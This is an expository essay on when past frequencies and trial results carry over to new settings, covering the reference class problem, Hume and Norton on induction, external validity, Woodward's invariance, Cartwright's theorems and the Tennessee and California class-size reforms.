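# When past frequencies carry over to new cases: causal invariance, external validity and AI agents

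## The problem of carrying a past frequency to a new case

Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in some class of past cases, and use it as a first estimate for a new case. Insurers do this with house fires and doctors with survival times. The method works only if whatever produced the past outcomes also operates in the new case. Philosophers, statisticians and social scientists have each tried to say when this condition holds. Their answers bear on forecasts about artificial intelligence, many of which start from how earlier technologies spread.

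The best-known warning about this problem is in Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912), which describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Until then, every visit has brought food, but those visits alone don't reveal why he comes. He is presumably raising the chicken to eat it, so he feeds it and kills it as part of the same plan.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how badly a count of past successes can mislead. The rule, which Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents as a special case of a wider family of rules, puts the chance of another success after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 feedings in 100 days, the estimate for the next day is 101/102, or about 99%. This is the highest estimate so far, and it applies to the day the chicken is killed. The rule treats the days as exchangeable, meaning that the order of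 the observations doesn't affect their probability. But order matters for a bird that someone is fattening, because it is too small to eat on day 3 and large enough by day 101.

Russell thought such reasoning can be sound, because probability is always relative to data. A man who has seen a great many white swans, and knows nothing else about them, can reasonably judge it probable that all swans are white. Finding a black swan would not show that he reasoned badly. But he should change his estimate if he learns something further that bears on it, such as that colour varies a good deal within many animal species. The chicken lacked this kind of further information about farming.

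### Which past cases to count

Every base rate comes from a set of past cases, called a reference class, which the forecaster has to choose. The chicken's last morning belongs to the class of mornings on which this man walked to the coop, and on all the earlier ones he had fed it. It also belongs to the class of mornings on which a farmer visits a full-grown chicken raised for meat, and on some of those the farmer kills the bird instead of feeding it. Both frequencies are correct. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

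The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with figures he admitted were fanciful. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true, and both apply to a consumptive Englishman, but a doctor can't tell from either whether to send him there, because neither measures how Madeira affects people who are both English and consumptive.

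In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but its use is limited. Each further detail shrinks the class, so the more closely past cases resemble the new one, the fewer there are. Two classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as Venn's do, and then neither is the narrower. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining probability as something other than a frequency does not avoid the problem of choosing a class, because versions of it return under the other main interpretations too.

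Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for people who make a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual case. A forecast about a single new technology looks like an individual case. Such forecasts usually rely on a technology base rate, a frequency drawn from the history of earlier technologies, such as how long they took to spread. It is far from obvious whether the class of earlier technologies should include the plough as well as the spreadsheet.

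### What licenses the step from old cases to new ones

A forecaster who has settled on a class still needs a reason to think its record bears on a case outside it. David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) raises this problem using the example of bread. Bread of a certain look has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next similar loaf to do the same. This expectation assumes, roughly, that things that look alike will go on having like effects. Pure reasoning cannot prove that assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the proof would be circular.

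Hume added that a thing's "secret nature" may change, and its effects with it, while everything people can observe about it stays the same, and he thought this sometimes happens. This possibility matters more for forecasting than the general doubt does.

Nature is not uniform in every respect. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. Past cases therefore support a forecast only where nature is uniform in the relevant respect, and a general principle of uniformity does not specify which respects are uniform.

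John Norton thinks no general principle could justify carrying past frequencies over to new cases. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares the inference that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two have the same form, but chemistry texts rely on inferences like the first after measuring a few samples, while the second is fragile. Norton attributes the difference to chemistry, since bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls the fact that licenses an induction its material postulate, and he thinks every induction rests on one. The postulate about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

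He argues that no universal rule can work, because a rule loose enough to be true everywhere is too vague to justify any particular inference, and one specific enough to be useful is a factual claim that holds only in some domains.

This turns Hume's circle of justifications into a chain, because the fact about elements rests on earlier inductions, which rest on other facts, and so on. Norton leaves open where the chain ends, but thinks it may end harmlessly in plain facts of experience. Henderson reports Elliott Sober's view that a regress of this kind could leave the sceptical conclusion largely intact. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) addresses a different challenge, Richard Dawid's description of inductions that seem reasonable although no local fact is available to justify them.

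A forecaster can probably leave both disputes open, because the practical advice in Norton's paper does not depend on how they are resolved. The paper recommends asking whether the licensing fact is true, which one can investigate, instead of asking how reliable "it has always happened, so it will happen again" is as a pattern of reasoning, which hardly anyone can judge. For the chicken, this would have meant finding out why the man keeps chickens, since another month of counting breakfasts would not have helped.

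It also helps in judging a failed forecast. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?* (2021), Norton imagines a place where every past winter has been snowy. If the climate there is stable, predicting snow is reasonable, and an occasional snowless winter is just bad luck. If the climate is warming, the past record did not warrant the prediction. A snowless winter can occur in either case, so a single miss or hit is poor evidence about whether anyone should have used the record.

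### Frequencies and effects

This report has so far used "frequency" for several quantities that carry over to new cases differently. The study setting is the place where someone observed the figure, and the target setting is the new place where someone wants to apply it. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard text on research design, discusses a reading programme that only some children volunteer for. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate how the quantities differ.

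Say a town has 1,000 children, of whom 400 have many books at home and 600 have few. Without the programme, 80% of the children with many books and 40% of the others would pass a reading test. The programme raises the pass rate by ten percentage points in both groups. The volunteers are 300 children with many books and only 100 with few.

The bare frequency, P(y), is the share of all children who pass, which is 60%. The conditional frequency, P(y|x), is the share who pass among those observed to be in the programme, which is 80% (320 of the 400 volunteers). The causal quantity, P(y|do(x)), is the share who would pass if somebody enrolled every child, which is 66%. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. If somebody kept every child out, 56% would pass, so the programme's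 causal effect is ten points. Anyone who compared volunteers with non-volunteers (80% against about 47%) would credit the programme with 33 points, though most of that difference comes from the books.

Now suppose a second town has the same mix of homes and the same quality of teaching, but its council enrols every child.

| | First town, volunteers only | Second town, every child enrolled |
|---|---|---|
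| Pass rate among all children | 60% | 66% |
| Pass rate among children in the programme | 80% | 66% |
| Pass rate if every child took part | 66% | 66% |
| Average gain caused by the programme | 10 points | 10 points |

Neither of the observed frequencies carries over to the new case, though nothing about how children learn to read has changed. The bare frequency depended on how many children joined, and the conditional frequency depended on which children joined, but the effect did not depend on either.

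Effects do not always carry over to new places. The ten-point gain did so partly because the example assumed it was the same for both kinds of children. If the programme had helped only those with many books at home, the average gain would be four points in these two towns and eight in a town where 80% of children have such homes. If a third town's teachers could not run the programme at all, there might be little or no gain. Someone deciding whether to enrol children needs to know the effect, but someone who only wants to predict next year's results, without intervening, can use the observed frequencies as long as children keep joining the programme in the same way.

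Measuring an effect is harder than counting, because the effect on a child is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe both. Shadish and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless the infant starts a special diet within weeks of birth. The same infant cannot both have the diet and go without it. A randomised trial gets round this by using chance, such as a coin toss, to decide who receives the treatment. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways no one thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. The trial measures only the average effect on the people in it. An average gain of ten points could include large gains for some of them and harm to others. Randomisation also doesn't make the people in the trial similar to people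 elsewhere.

### External validity

Social scientists have called that last gap a problem of external validity since the middle of the twentieth century. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide for researchers on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, from external validity, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect can be generalised. They thought an experiment without internal validity was meaningless, but warned that design features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other. They also wrote that the question of external validity, like that of inductive inference, is never completely answered, which is Hume's problem of induction.

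They also listed ways external validity can fail. A test given before a lesson may make pupils more responsive to it. The people selected for the study may respond differently from others. Pupils may behave differently because they are in an experiment, and earlier treatments may change the effect of later ones. In each case, something about the study helped produce the result and may be missing elsewhere.

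Shadish and colleagues define external validity as the validity of inferences about whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and measurements. This wording applies validity to the conclusions drawn from an experiment rather than to the experiment itself, so one trial can support a sound conclusion about the next town and an unsound one about another country. Shadish and colleagues stress that most experiments are local, often with a single setting, one version of the treatment and whichever participants were convenient. One of their cases is Endostatin, a drug that Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported in the 1990s to shrink tumours. Other respected laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs shipped from Folkman's laboratory. They succeeded after their scientists travelled there to learn how to make, store and handle the drug,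 and where and how deep to inject it. The effect was real but depended on details that the original team could not have listed in full.

The definitions do not fully settle what counts as success. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright point out in a 2018 article, quoted at length in *Validity*, a set of teaching notes on trial design, that "the same result" may mean only that the causal connection holds in the new place, or also that the average effect is the same size. They find the all-or-nothing notion of external validity often unhelpful, a criticism Cartwright had already developed with Jeremy Hardie. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that researchers cannot leave external validity until a study is over, because without assumptions about it they cannot name the conditions that enabled the cause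 to work.

*External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson 2024) treats external validity as a relation between the effects that mechanisms produce in different settings. A mechanism here is the process that fixes the value of one variable from its direct causes. It is one part of a setting's causal structure, which consists of all the causes of the outcome and the way they combine. Two settings need not match in every part of this structure, since the ten-point effect held in both towns even though they enrolled their children in quite different ways. But Endostatin failed in competent laboratories because of details of handling, so we need to know which parts the two settings must share.

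## Woodward's account of invariance

No two settings are identical, so a forecaster who wants to carry a relationship over to a new setting has to work out which differences matter. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the philosopher James Woodward (2000) calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold as various other conditions change. Its domain of invariance, as he calls it, is the set of changes under which it would still hold. If every difference between the original setting and the new one lies inside this domain, the relationship should hold there too.

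Woodward wanted to understand how fields such as biology and economics can explain things when so few of their generalisations hold without exception. His account is also useful for forecasting, but applying it takes some care, because a relationship that holds under one kind of change can fail under another.

### Interventions

Woodward is most interested in changes that are interventions, and he sets out four conditions a change must meet to count as one. In these conditions, I is the intervention, X is the variable it changes, and Y is the outcome that X supposedly affects.

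- M1: I changes X from the value it would otherwise have had, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
- M2: According to the claim under test, this change in X should change Y.
- M3: I affects Y, if at all, only through X. It does not act on Y by another route or alter how Y responds to its other causes, and anything that causes I must also affect Y only through X.
- M4: I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

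In a drug trial, I could be the doctor's decision about who gets the drug. If the doctor gives it to the healthier patients, the trial violates M4. If the patients find out which group they are in, and those on the drug recover faster because they feel hopeful, the trial violates M3. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, the doctor's decision will be correlated with the bacterium's death, which also affects recovery. This violates neither condition, because the bacterium's death is part of how the drug works.

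Woodward's main example is a barometer. In some region, low air pressure is the only cause of both storms and low barometer readings, and the barometer has no effect on the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days in every 100, and each of those days brings a low reading and a storm. A storm then follows every low reading and no high one. Now suppose someone uses a random number generator each morning to choose high or low, and nails the dial in that position. Storms still come on about 20% of days whether the dial is set to high or low, so the correlation has disappeared. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | low reading) was 100%, but P(storm | do(low reading)) is 20%.

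Random settings matter because a freely chosen setting can still depend on the air pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match it. The dial and the storm remain correlated, even though the dial has no effect on the storm. An intervention also doesn't need a person. Any process that meets the four conditions counts, which is what people usually mean by a natural experiment.

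All four conditions use causal language, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circle is vicious, because the conditions concern causal relationships other than the one being tested between X and Y. Testing a causal claim therefore requires some prior causal knowledge. The person with the nail, for example, must already know that the random number generator has no connection with the air pressure.

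### Laws, springs and degrees of invariance

Philosophers have traditionally divided true generalisations into laws of nature and accidents. Woodward's example of an accident is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Dropping a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime, so this generalisation fails under every intervention that could test it. It would still have held if Mars had been in a different position, but any truth would survive many changes of that kind. Woodward therefore counts a generalisation as invariant only if it holds under at least some interventions on the variables it relates.

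Hooke's law meets this standard, although most people would not call it a law of nature. It gives the force a spring exerts as F = −kX, where X is how far the spring has been stretched and k is a constant for that type of spring. Within limits, the formula still gives the correct force when someone stretches the spring to a new length. It fails if they stretch the spring too far. It also fails at modest lengths if they heat the spring to a high temperature, cut it, or bend it out of shape while stretching it, and nobody can list all such conditions.

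On the traditional view, these exceptions disqualify the spring formula as a law. Woodward replies that the ideal gas law fails at very high pressures, and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism fail at scales where quantum effects matter, yet physicists call both laws and use them to explain things. He thinks they differ from the spring formula only in degree, in that they hold under more changes and physicists can describe more simply where they fail. Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, again characterises laws by a kind of independence from background conditions.

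Having no exceptions is not sufficient either. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, but stopping the pills would make no difference.

Some relationships are clearly more invariant than others. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some conditions where that law breaks down. For most pairs of generalisations, neither holds everywhere the other does, and there is no common scale for ranking them. Woodward then relies on a judgement about which changes matter in a given field. Economists want a theory of choice to hold when prices or information change, but they care little if it fails after brain surgery. A forecaster can be more specific, because the changes that matter are the differences between the study setting and the target setting.

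Woodward also separates invariance from scope, the number of actual systems a generalisation describes. If only one spring in the universe had a particular value of k, the formula with that value would have very narrow scope, but it could still hold across a wide range of stretching and many changes in the spring's surroundings. Adding more past cases to a reference class shows that a pattern has wider scope, but it shows little about what would happen if conditions changed unless the added cases varied in relevant ways.

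### What makes a relationship causal and what lets it travel

A relationship is causal if it holds under interventions on the cause. This is easy to confuse with a second property, which is holding across different background conditions, meaning factors that are not part of the relationship itself. The second property allows a relationship to apply in new places.

Woodward contrasts two cases in *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a post about his book *Causation with a Human Face*. Someone shot through the heart at close range will die, and would still have died in different weather, with a different income or in better health. A sheet of paper dropped from a tall building lands at a particular spot in the street. Dropping it at that place and time caused it to land there, but with slightly different wind or traffic it would have landed somewhere else. Both relationships are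 causal, but only the one between the shot and the death is of much use for predicting what will happen on another day.

So a relationship can be causal even if it doesn't hold in other settings. Nor does holding in many settings make a relationship causal. The link between barometer readings and storms would survive a change in the leadership of China, and it could well hold in every town in a region for a century, but it fails as soon as someone smashes the barometer.

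Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, gives an example that helps explain fragile relationships. Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but it would not if Billy were absent or had promised nothing. Woodward makes the case less puzzling by splitting it into steps. Billy's promise leads to his throw in a fair range of circumstances, and rocks break bottles in a great many. To predict whether Suzy's scratch would break a bottle elsewhere, someone would mainly need to find out whether Billy was there and had made the same promise.

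A regularity can support good predictions without being causal. People can use a barometer to forecast storms as long as air pressure continues to drive both the reading and the weather, and nobody interferes with the barometer. In one of Woodward's examples, a museum keeps all its Sisley paintings in room 18. A visitor who knows this can correctly infer that a painting in room 17 is not by Sisley, though moving a Sisley into room 17 would not change who painted it. Similarly, because all drivers in England keep to the left, we can reliably predict that the next driver will too, but we could no longer do so if the government ordered everyone to the right. Something maintains each of these patterns, such as a museum policy or a convention. The forecaster needs a reason to think that it will persist and that nobody will interfere.

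In a 1944 passage that Woodward quotes, the economist Trygve Haavelmo gives an example of a causal relationship that holds only while the conditions around it stay the same. He imagines testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its maximum speed at each pressure on the throttle. The results could be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. Pressing the pedal changes the speed, so the relationship passes the test for causation. But it would change on a hill, in a headwind, with a different fuel mixture or after someone cleaned the spark plugs, and it would fail if someone pressed hard enough to break the pedal. Haavelmo called such relationships low in autonomy, because they depend on many other relationships holding at the same time. The principles of thermodynamics that govern the engine are highly autonomous, because they still hold whatever happens to the other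 parts of the car.

More speed tests on the same road would make the throttle figures more precise but no more reliable on a hill. Long statistical records can have the same weakness. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Robert Lucas argued that they could not, because higher inflation creates jobs only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of what they themselves sell, and they soon stop making that mistake. If Lucas was right, a century of data supported predictions only while governments did not try to exploit the pattern, because the people whose behavior produced it would adapt.

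### Cartwright's two theorems

Much of this rests on the claim that invariance under intervention is a mark of causation. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Nancy Cartwright complains that philosophers had mostly assumed this or argued for it from examples, without distinguishing between several meanings of "intervention" and "invariance". She shows that the claim is true on some meanings and false on others. Her proofs cover deterministic systems in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. She also assumes, among other things, that no two things cause each other and that quantities are related only when causal laws make them so.

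Her first theorem concerns interventions that replace a causal law. In a version of the barometer example with invented numbers, let P be the fall in air pressure, B the fall in the barometer and S the strength of the storm, with two causal laws, B = 2P and S = 3P. These imply S = 1.5B, which is true but is not a causal law. Nailing the dial replaces the law B = 2P with a fixed value, say B = 10. The causal law S = 3P still holds, but S = 1.5B does not, because it was derived using B = 2P.

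Cartwright proves in general that a true equation states a causal law if and only if it stays true when interventions of this kind set the variables on its right-hand side, singly or together, to any values they can take. A causal law stays true because the intervention removes only the laws that fix those variables and the laws by which earlier causes produce the effect through them. Other true equations fail this test because they can be derived only by using something that an intervention removes.

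Her second set of results concerns interventions that change only the values of quantities and leave every law in place. Suppose each quantity has its own outside cause, so that B = 2P + u and S = 3P + v, where u might be a knock to the dial and v some other influence on the storm. It follows that S = 1.5B − 1.5u + v. This equation stays true however hard someone knocks the dial, even though the dial does not cause storms. Under such interventions every true equation is invariant, whether causal or not, so invariance cannot be used to test for causation.

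Checking the size of the changes works instead. If P, u and v vary independently and by equal amounts, the best straight-line fit to the data is S = 1.2B plus an error term. Someone who took this equation as causal would expect a knock that moves the dial by 5 to strengthen the storm by 6, but the storm would not change. Cartwright proves that such an equation, even one that leaves out some causes, gives the right causal weights if and only if it correctly predicts how the effect changes when the outside cause of any one of its variables changes and all other outside causes stay fixed. She doubts that "invariance" is still a natural name for this condition.

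The test is hard to carry out because the outside causes that must stay fixed include ones nobody has identified. If the air pressure happened to shift by the right amount just as someone knocked the dial, the false equation would pass. Choosing the moment at random makes such a coincidence unlikely but does not rule it out. When the variables on the right-hand side affect one another, the tester also has to know how they do so before knowing what change to expect. Cartwright concludes that writers on causation put too much weight on manipulation, because the theorems need only the right kind of variation, whether or not a person produces it. Woodward allows for natural interventions too, so the two are closer on this point than her criticism may suggest.

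Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, objects that researchers have only data, not the causal system itself, and that several causal structures may fit the same data equally well. He redefines intervention to account for all the structures that fit, and argues that some causally correct equations then fail the invariance test. The inference from invariance to causation still holds, but it relies on assumptions that are difficult to check, such as that researchers could intervene on any variable in their model. Kawalec also reports that Daniel Hausman and Woodward replied to Cartwright in 2004 by explicitly defining an "arrow-breaking" intervention, which sets a variable's value regardless of its usual causes, much as the nail does.

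This sharpens the concept but does not solve a problem that Cartwright raises at the end of her paper. Someone planning a randomised trial has to judge whether their way of giving the treatment replaces the law that governs who gets treated or adds another influence to it. The two cases require different tests, and she admits that she does not know how to tell them apart in practice.

The test is also limited for forecasting, because nailing the dial doesn't change the laws that connect pressure with storms. It can show that a relationship is causal in this region, but not that it holds in a region where storms have other causes. Causal diagrams can record such a difference with a selection node, which marks a mechanism that may differ between two settings.

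### Breadth and guidance

The idea of a generalisation holding across backgrounds also covers two things. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that Woodward's examples of stable generalisations have different virtues. They use "stability" for holding across backgrounds, partly because Woodward has sometimes reserved "invariance" for holding under interventions.

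One virtue is breadth, which means holding in a wider range of circumstances. Pregnancy sometimes causes pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, by causing thrombosis, or blood clots. The generalisation that thrombosis causes embolism is broader, because it also covers clots from smoking or birth control pills. A doctor can apply it to any patient with a clot without finding out how the clot arose.

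The other virtue is guidance, which means stating the conditions under which the relationship holds. High cholesterol causes heart disease, but only if it is low-density cholesterol. Saying that high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease gives the doctor something to check, even though it covers the same cases as the statement about high cholesterol.

A causal claim that covers more cases can be less safe to act on. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and makes others worse, and no usable test can tell the two groups apart. "The treatment causes recovery" covers all the recoveries, while "the treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" leaves some out but is much safer to act on. They think the choice depends on whether the user cares more about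 missing benefits or about causing harm. Someone applying a result in an unfamiliar setting probably has more reason to prefer the safer claim, because a broad claim with unstated exceptions doesn't help them recognize when one applies.

Woodward had partly dealt with this in earlier work, though not under these names. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) point out that any true generalisation holds under endless irrelevant changes, such as a change in the price of tea in China, so holding under background changes cannot be what makes it explanatory. Yet a generalisation that holds under more of them often does seem to explain more. They answer that a generalisation is sensitive to its background when it omits a variable on which the outcome depends, and that the remedy is to include that variable. For example, Galileo's law gives the height of a fall in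 metres as about 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds. This works on Earth but fails on Mars, because the law omits the planet's mass and radius. Newton's laws include both variables, so they hold on both planets.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that this favors guidance and does not account for breadth. That seems right, but the remedy is still the more useful one for a forecaster who can measure the missing variable in the target setting. It does not help with a variable that nobody has thought of.

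### How anyone knows the range

A forecaster who defends using a past frequency by claiming that the relationship behind it is invariant will likely be asked how they know. All their evidence comes from conditions that have already occurred, but the domain of invariance may also include new ones. The forecaster therefore seems to be supporting one past record with another, which raises Hume's problem of induction again.

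Woodward acknowledges that scientists' expectations about what will be invariant rest on discoveries about which relationships have held in the past and under which changes. He says this even of physicists' demand that fundamental laws be the same at all times and places. But he denies that anyone needs to know exactly where a domain ends. A case can lie well inside a boundary that is vague or unknown. A nineteenth-century physicist could explain a great deal with Maxwell's equations while having false beliefs, or none, about where they fail. Economists can apply rational choice theory to buyers and sellers in a market even though it does badly with ordinary voters.

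This is a good answer when the new case resembles cases already tested. It is weaker when the case is of a new kind, as one of Woodward's own examples suggests. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene of a pair has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. The geneticist L. C. Dunn discovered that a gene for taillessness in house mice does not follow this law, an exception no one could have predicted from the law itself. Biologists often have to check gene by gene whether the law holds, either by looking for direct evidence or by applying the law and seeing whether it works. A forecaster usually can't use the second method, because the forecast is due before the outcome is known.

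Knowledge of mechanisms partly solves this problem. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing a chemical that crosses a small gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. The release depends on a channel that responds to voltage. As Blanchard and colleagues note, drawing on the philosopher Michael Strevens, anyone who knows these steps can work out that the signal will fail if the channel malfunctions or if a drug already occupies the receptors, even if they have never seen it fail. Similarly, a mechanic knows that Haavelmo's throttle figures will be wrong on a steep hill without driving up one to check. This knowledge also comes from past cases, so it would not have satisfied Hume. But those cases involve channels, receptors and engines in many different settings, so they can reveal conditions under which a relationship would fail, even if no one has observed the relationship under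 those conditions.

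## Cartwright and Hardie on moving from "it works there" to "it will work here"

Officials considering a programme often know that it succeeded in a randomised trial, but not much about how it works. Organisations such as the Cochrane Collaboration in medicine and the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse collect such trials for them. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie object to the word "works", because a good trial shows only that a programme worked for the people in it, at that time and place. Their book *Evidence-Based Policy: A Practical Guide to Doing It Better* (2012) is about what else officials have to find out before they can expect a programme to work for them.

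In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and Cartwright (2012) distinguish a fact's truth from its relevance. Even if God gave officials an encyclopaedia of every true statement, they would still have to work out which entries are relevant to their decision.

### The effectiveness argument

Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, holds that a fact is evidence for a prediction only relative to a good argument that leads from one to the other. She looks for the weakest valid argument that could take someone from a trial to a prediction about a new place, and arrives at three premises:

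1. The policy can play a causal role in producing the outcome in the study setting.
2. If it can do so there, it can also do so in the target setting.
3. The support factors it needs are present for at least some individuals in the target setting.

It follows that the policy will contribute to the outcome for some individuals in the target setting. A factor's causal role is what it contributes to an outcome in a given setting, and a support factor is something that must be present for a cause to produce its effect.

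To show what the trial adds, Cartwright supposes that each person's outcome in the study setting follows a causal law of this form:

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here y(i) is the outcome for person i, x(i) is how much of the treatment they get, b(i) is the effect of each unit of treatment on their outcome, z(i) covers the causes that act separately from the treatment, and a is a constant. In an ideal trial, random assignment gives the two groups the same average b and z. When researchers subtract one group's average outcome from the other's, a and z cancel, which leaves the average of b multiplied by the difference in treatment. If the average of b is above zero, b must be positive for someone, so the treatment helped at least one person in the trial.

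People often drop the i's and write y = a + bx + z, which makes b look like a constant. Cartwright thinks b is rarely constant, because b(i) depends on which support factors person i has. In the earlier reading example, the programme helped only children with many books at home, so its average effect was larger in a town with more such children, even though the same law held in every town.

A trial is therefore direct evidence for the first premise and only indirect evidence for the conclusion. If the second or third premise is false, the trial has no bearing on the prediction, however well the researchers ran it. Cartwright thinks the second premise needs a lot of theory to support it. The third needs theory to identify the support factors and local knowledge to find out whether anyone has them. No organisation collects this information the way Cochrane collects trials.

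### Support factors and Mackie's bonfire

The idea of a support factor rests on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1965 argument that what we ordinarily call causes are INUS conditions, which are insufficient but necessary parts of unnecessary but sufficient conditions. Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, explain this with a bonfire. A lighted match, logs and dry brush are together sufficient to make one. The match is insufficient by itself but necessary to this combination, since logs and brush don't light themselves. The combination is unnecessary, because straw, packing cases and a cigarette lighter would also make a bonfire. If we call the match the cause, the logs and brush are its support factors.

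Epidemiologists draw each sufficient combination as a pie and each factor in it as a slice. A policy is usually a single slice. A trial can show that the policy belongs to some pie without identifying the other slices.

Mackie was writing about effects that either happen or don't. For quantities such as test scores, a complete pie contributes to the total, and other causes may add to that contribution or work against it. Cartwright and Stegenga compare this to lifting something with a magnet. The magnet has no effect unless the object contains a metal such as iron, and even then the object may be too heavy. However many trials an industrial magnet had succeeded in, people would still check what was in a heap of rubbish before hiring one to clear it.

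The converse of Mackie's account is false, because some INUS conditions are not causes. In Woodward's barometer example, a low reading is sufficient for a storm but does not cause it.

### Why similarity is the wrong test

Cartwright and Hardie make four objections to the usual advice about external validity, which is to expect the same treatment to have the same result if the new population is similar enough to the old one. A World Bank blog review of their book describes these objections.

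They find "the same treatment" too vague, because one programme fits many descriptions. A programme that teaches mothers about nutrition may also be one that teaches the person who controls the family's food, and a planner has to know which description the new programme must fit. If "the same result" means an effect of the same size, it is far too much to expect. The average effect depends on everyone's b(i), so it would normally match only if both places had the same mix of people and circumstances.

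They also think that requiring populations to be similar is too demanding, and that similarity is the wrong idea. They discuss a paper that lists many characteristics of the group studied in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. If the findings apply only to people with all those characteristics, the study may not have been worth doing. It isn't clear why the list includes those characteristics and leaves out others. And copying the original mix of people is wasteful when planners could give the treatment mainly to those who benefit.

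Cartwright (2011), in *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?*, accepts that similarity can matter, but only when it supports a premise in a good argument. The US Department of Education warns that trials on white suburban populations are not strong evidence for large inner-city schools with mostly minority pupils. She complains that such warnings hide the argument. An official needs to know which premise might fail in the inner city, perhaps because schools there lack a particular support factor. Specifying which similarities matter requires working out most of this first.

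### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In the late 1980s, researchers running the STAR trial in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to regular classes or to small classes with about seven fewer pupils. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, cite the economist Alan Krueger's estimate that the small classes raised kindergarten test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

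California followed in 1996, offering schools $650 a year for each pupil in a class of 20 or fewer, from kindergarten to third grade. Classes shrank from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The Tennessee trial had used only schools with enough space and no shortage of qualified teachers, but California reduced class sizes in almost all its schools within a few years. The official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), reports that the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46% in three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% by the second year. Many schools took the extra classrooms from special education, and others used space meant for music, arts, athletics or childcare.

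Hardie and Cartwright say that reducing class sizes worked in Tennessee and failed in California. On their account, smaller classes could have played the same causal role in both states, but California lacked the support factors, so the third premise was false.

The evidence on test scores is less clear. Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their findings inconclusive. California had no statewide tests from before the reform, and by 2001 it had too few large classes left for a comparison. Stecher, McCaffrey and Bugliari (2003), in *The Relationship between Exposure to Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, report that in earlier comparisons, third-graders in small classes scored 0.04 to 0.1 standard deviations higher than those in large ones. These results were similar to Tennessee's where the two could be compared directly. But an extra year in small classes was not strongly associated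 with achievement.

Jepsen and Rivkin estimate that having ten fewer pupils in a class raised scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading, if the teachers stayed the same. Having a first-year teacher instead of an experienced one lowered scores by about 0.10 and 0.07. A school that cut its classes from 30 to 20 but replaced all its experienced teachers with beginners would therefore have gained almost nothing. Few schools changed that much. By 1997, changes in teachers' experience and certification across the state had lowered mathematics scores by only about 0.01 standard deviations, and the reform still had a net benefit of 0.116 in mathematics and 0.074 in reading. Both figures were larger by 2001, when more schools had small classes and fewer teachers were new.

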